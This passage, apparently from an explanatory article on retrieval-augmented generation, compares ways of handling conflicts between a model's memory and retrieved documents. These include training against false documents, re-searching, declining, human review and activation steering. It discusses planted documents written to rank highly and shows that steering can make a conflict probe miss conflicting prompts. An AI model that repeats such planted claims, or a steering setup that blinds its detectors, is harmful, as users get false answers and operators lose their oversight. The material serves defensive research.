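The model became much better at resisting false documents and lost only 3 points when its memory was wrong. On simpler questions the gain was much smaller, from 62.5% to 66.0%, but the model lost nothing when its memory was wrong. Contrary to the abstract, the method did reduce accuracy in some cases where the documents were fully accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on multi-step questions with correct documents fell from 78.1% to 73.8%. Giving more weight to document-based answers during training eliminated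 this kind of loss and kept most of the improvement.

Part of the method deliberately protects answers from memory. When one does worse than average, the training multiplies its penalty by a factor between 0.01 and 1. In the main experiment, the factor settled at 0.01 within eight steps, so the training barely penalized mistakes from memory. To balance this, the method gives document-based answers an extra reward for doing better than other document-based answers, because documents are more likely to be current.

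It's unclear how well this would work for facts that change after training, because the rewards depend on an answer key that is correct at the time. A model trained in early 2024 could be rewarded for answering that Adam Selipsky was head of Amazon Web Services when a false document named somebody else. After Matt Garman took over, a correct news item would look much like one of those false documents. The model would be as confident in its old answer as before, since its weights hadn't changed.

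### Choosing a response to an alarm

If an operator can't tell which source is wrong, the best response depends on how costly each mistake would be. Suppose the only options are to follow the document or to reject it and use the model's memory, and *p* is the probability that the document is false. Rejecting it is better when:

*p* × cost of following a false document > (1 − *p*) × cost of rejecting a true one

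With the alarm from the earlier example, *p* is only 1 in 112. Rejecting the document would make sense only if following a false one were more than 111 times as costly as rejecting a true one. That might be the case for a drug dose or a bank account number, but probably not for a film's release date. The system has other options too:

| Response | Suits cases where | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | Independent sources are available | Finding copies of the same error, or more planted documents |
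| Give both answers | The user can judge between them | Making a false claim look like a serious alternative |
| Decline to answer | A wrong answer would be dangerous | Withholding correct updates |
| Ask a person | Alarms are rare or the stakes are high | Too many alarms for anyone to check carefully |
| Steer the model towards memory | The operator knows the document is false | Restoring an outdated answer |
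| Steer the model towards the context | The operator knows the memory is outdated | Repeating a planted claim |

Searching again is a sensible first step because it can provide new evidence. *ClashEval* tested something similar by adding four related documents to each question. The share of false documents that GPT-4o followed fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while the share of correct ones it followed fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus benefited less. The share of false documents it followed fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but the share of correct ones fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. Repeating the same search would help less against an attacker, whose documents are written to rank highly for that question. The system should search a different collection or go directly to a trusted source.

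Giving both answers preserves a correct update even when the system can't verify it. This is most useful when the response includes dates and sources, as in "Adam Selipsky led Amazon Web Services until June 2024, when Matt Garman took over, according to this news item." It works poorly when one answer is plainly false, such as Tokyo as the capital of France. An agent that has to enter a single value in a form can't give both answers.

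Declining to answer prevents the model from repeating a planted claim, but with the detector described above, the system would decline about 10% of honest queries, including many where the document correctly updated the model's memory. Such updates are the main reason for using RAG.

Human review has the same problem. A service with 10,000 queries a day would produce about 1,008 alarms, of which 9 would be real. At two minutes each, checking them would take almost 34 hours of work a day. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one may also stop looking closely. An operator could reserve review for alarms that also involve an unfamiliar source, a fact that doesn't change or an action that is hard to reverse.

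Steering changes the model's answer by editing its activations. SpARE, the sparse-autoencoder method from Zhao and colleagues, removes features associated with one source and adds features associated with the other. On NQ-Swap, steering Llama 3 8B towards the context raised the share of answers that matched it from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering towards memory had a smaller effect, both with SpARE and with the other methods Zhao and colleagues tested.

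SpARE can't choose which way to steer, so the operator has to know which source to trust before using it. Sometimes neither direction is necessary because both sources are right. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the context reports that Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the question asks what notable award he is known for. Llama 2 7B answers with the Nobel Prize when steered towards the context, and with the Turing Award, which he also won, when steered towards memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may involve more than two sources and suggest using another model as a critic.

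Steering can also make a conflict harder to detect. After SpARE steered Llama 3 8B towards answering from memory, a conflict probe became worse at recognizing the conflicting prompts, although the conflicting document was still in the context. An operator who uses both a probe and steering should therefore record the probe's score before steering.
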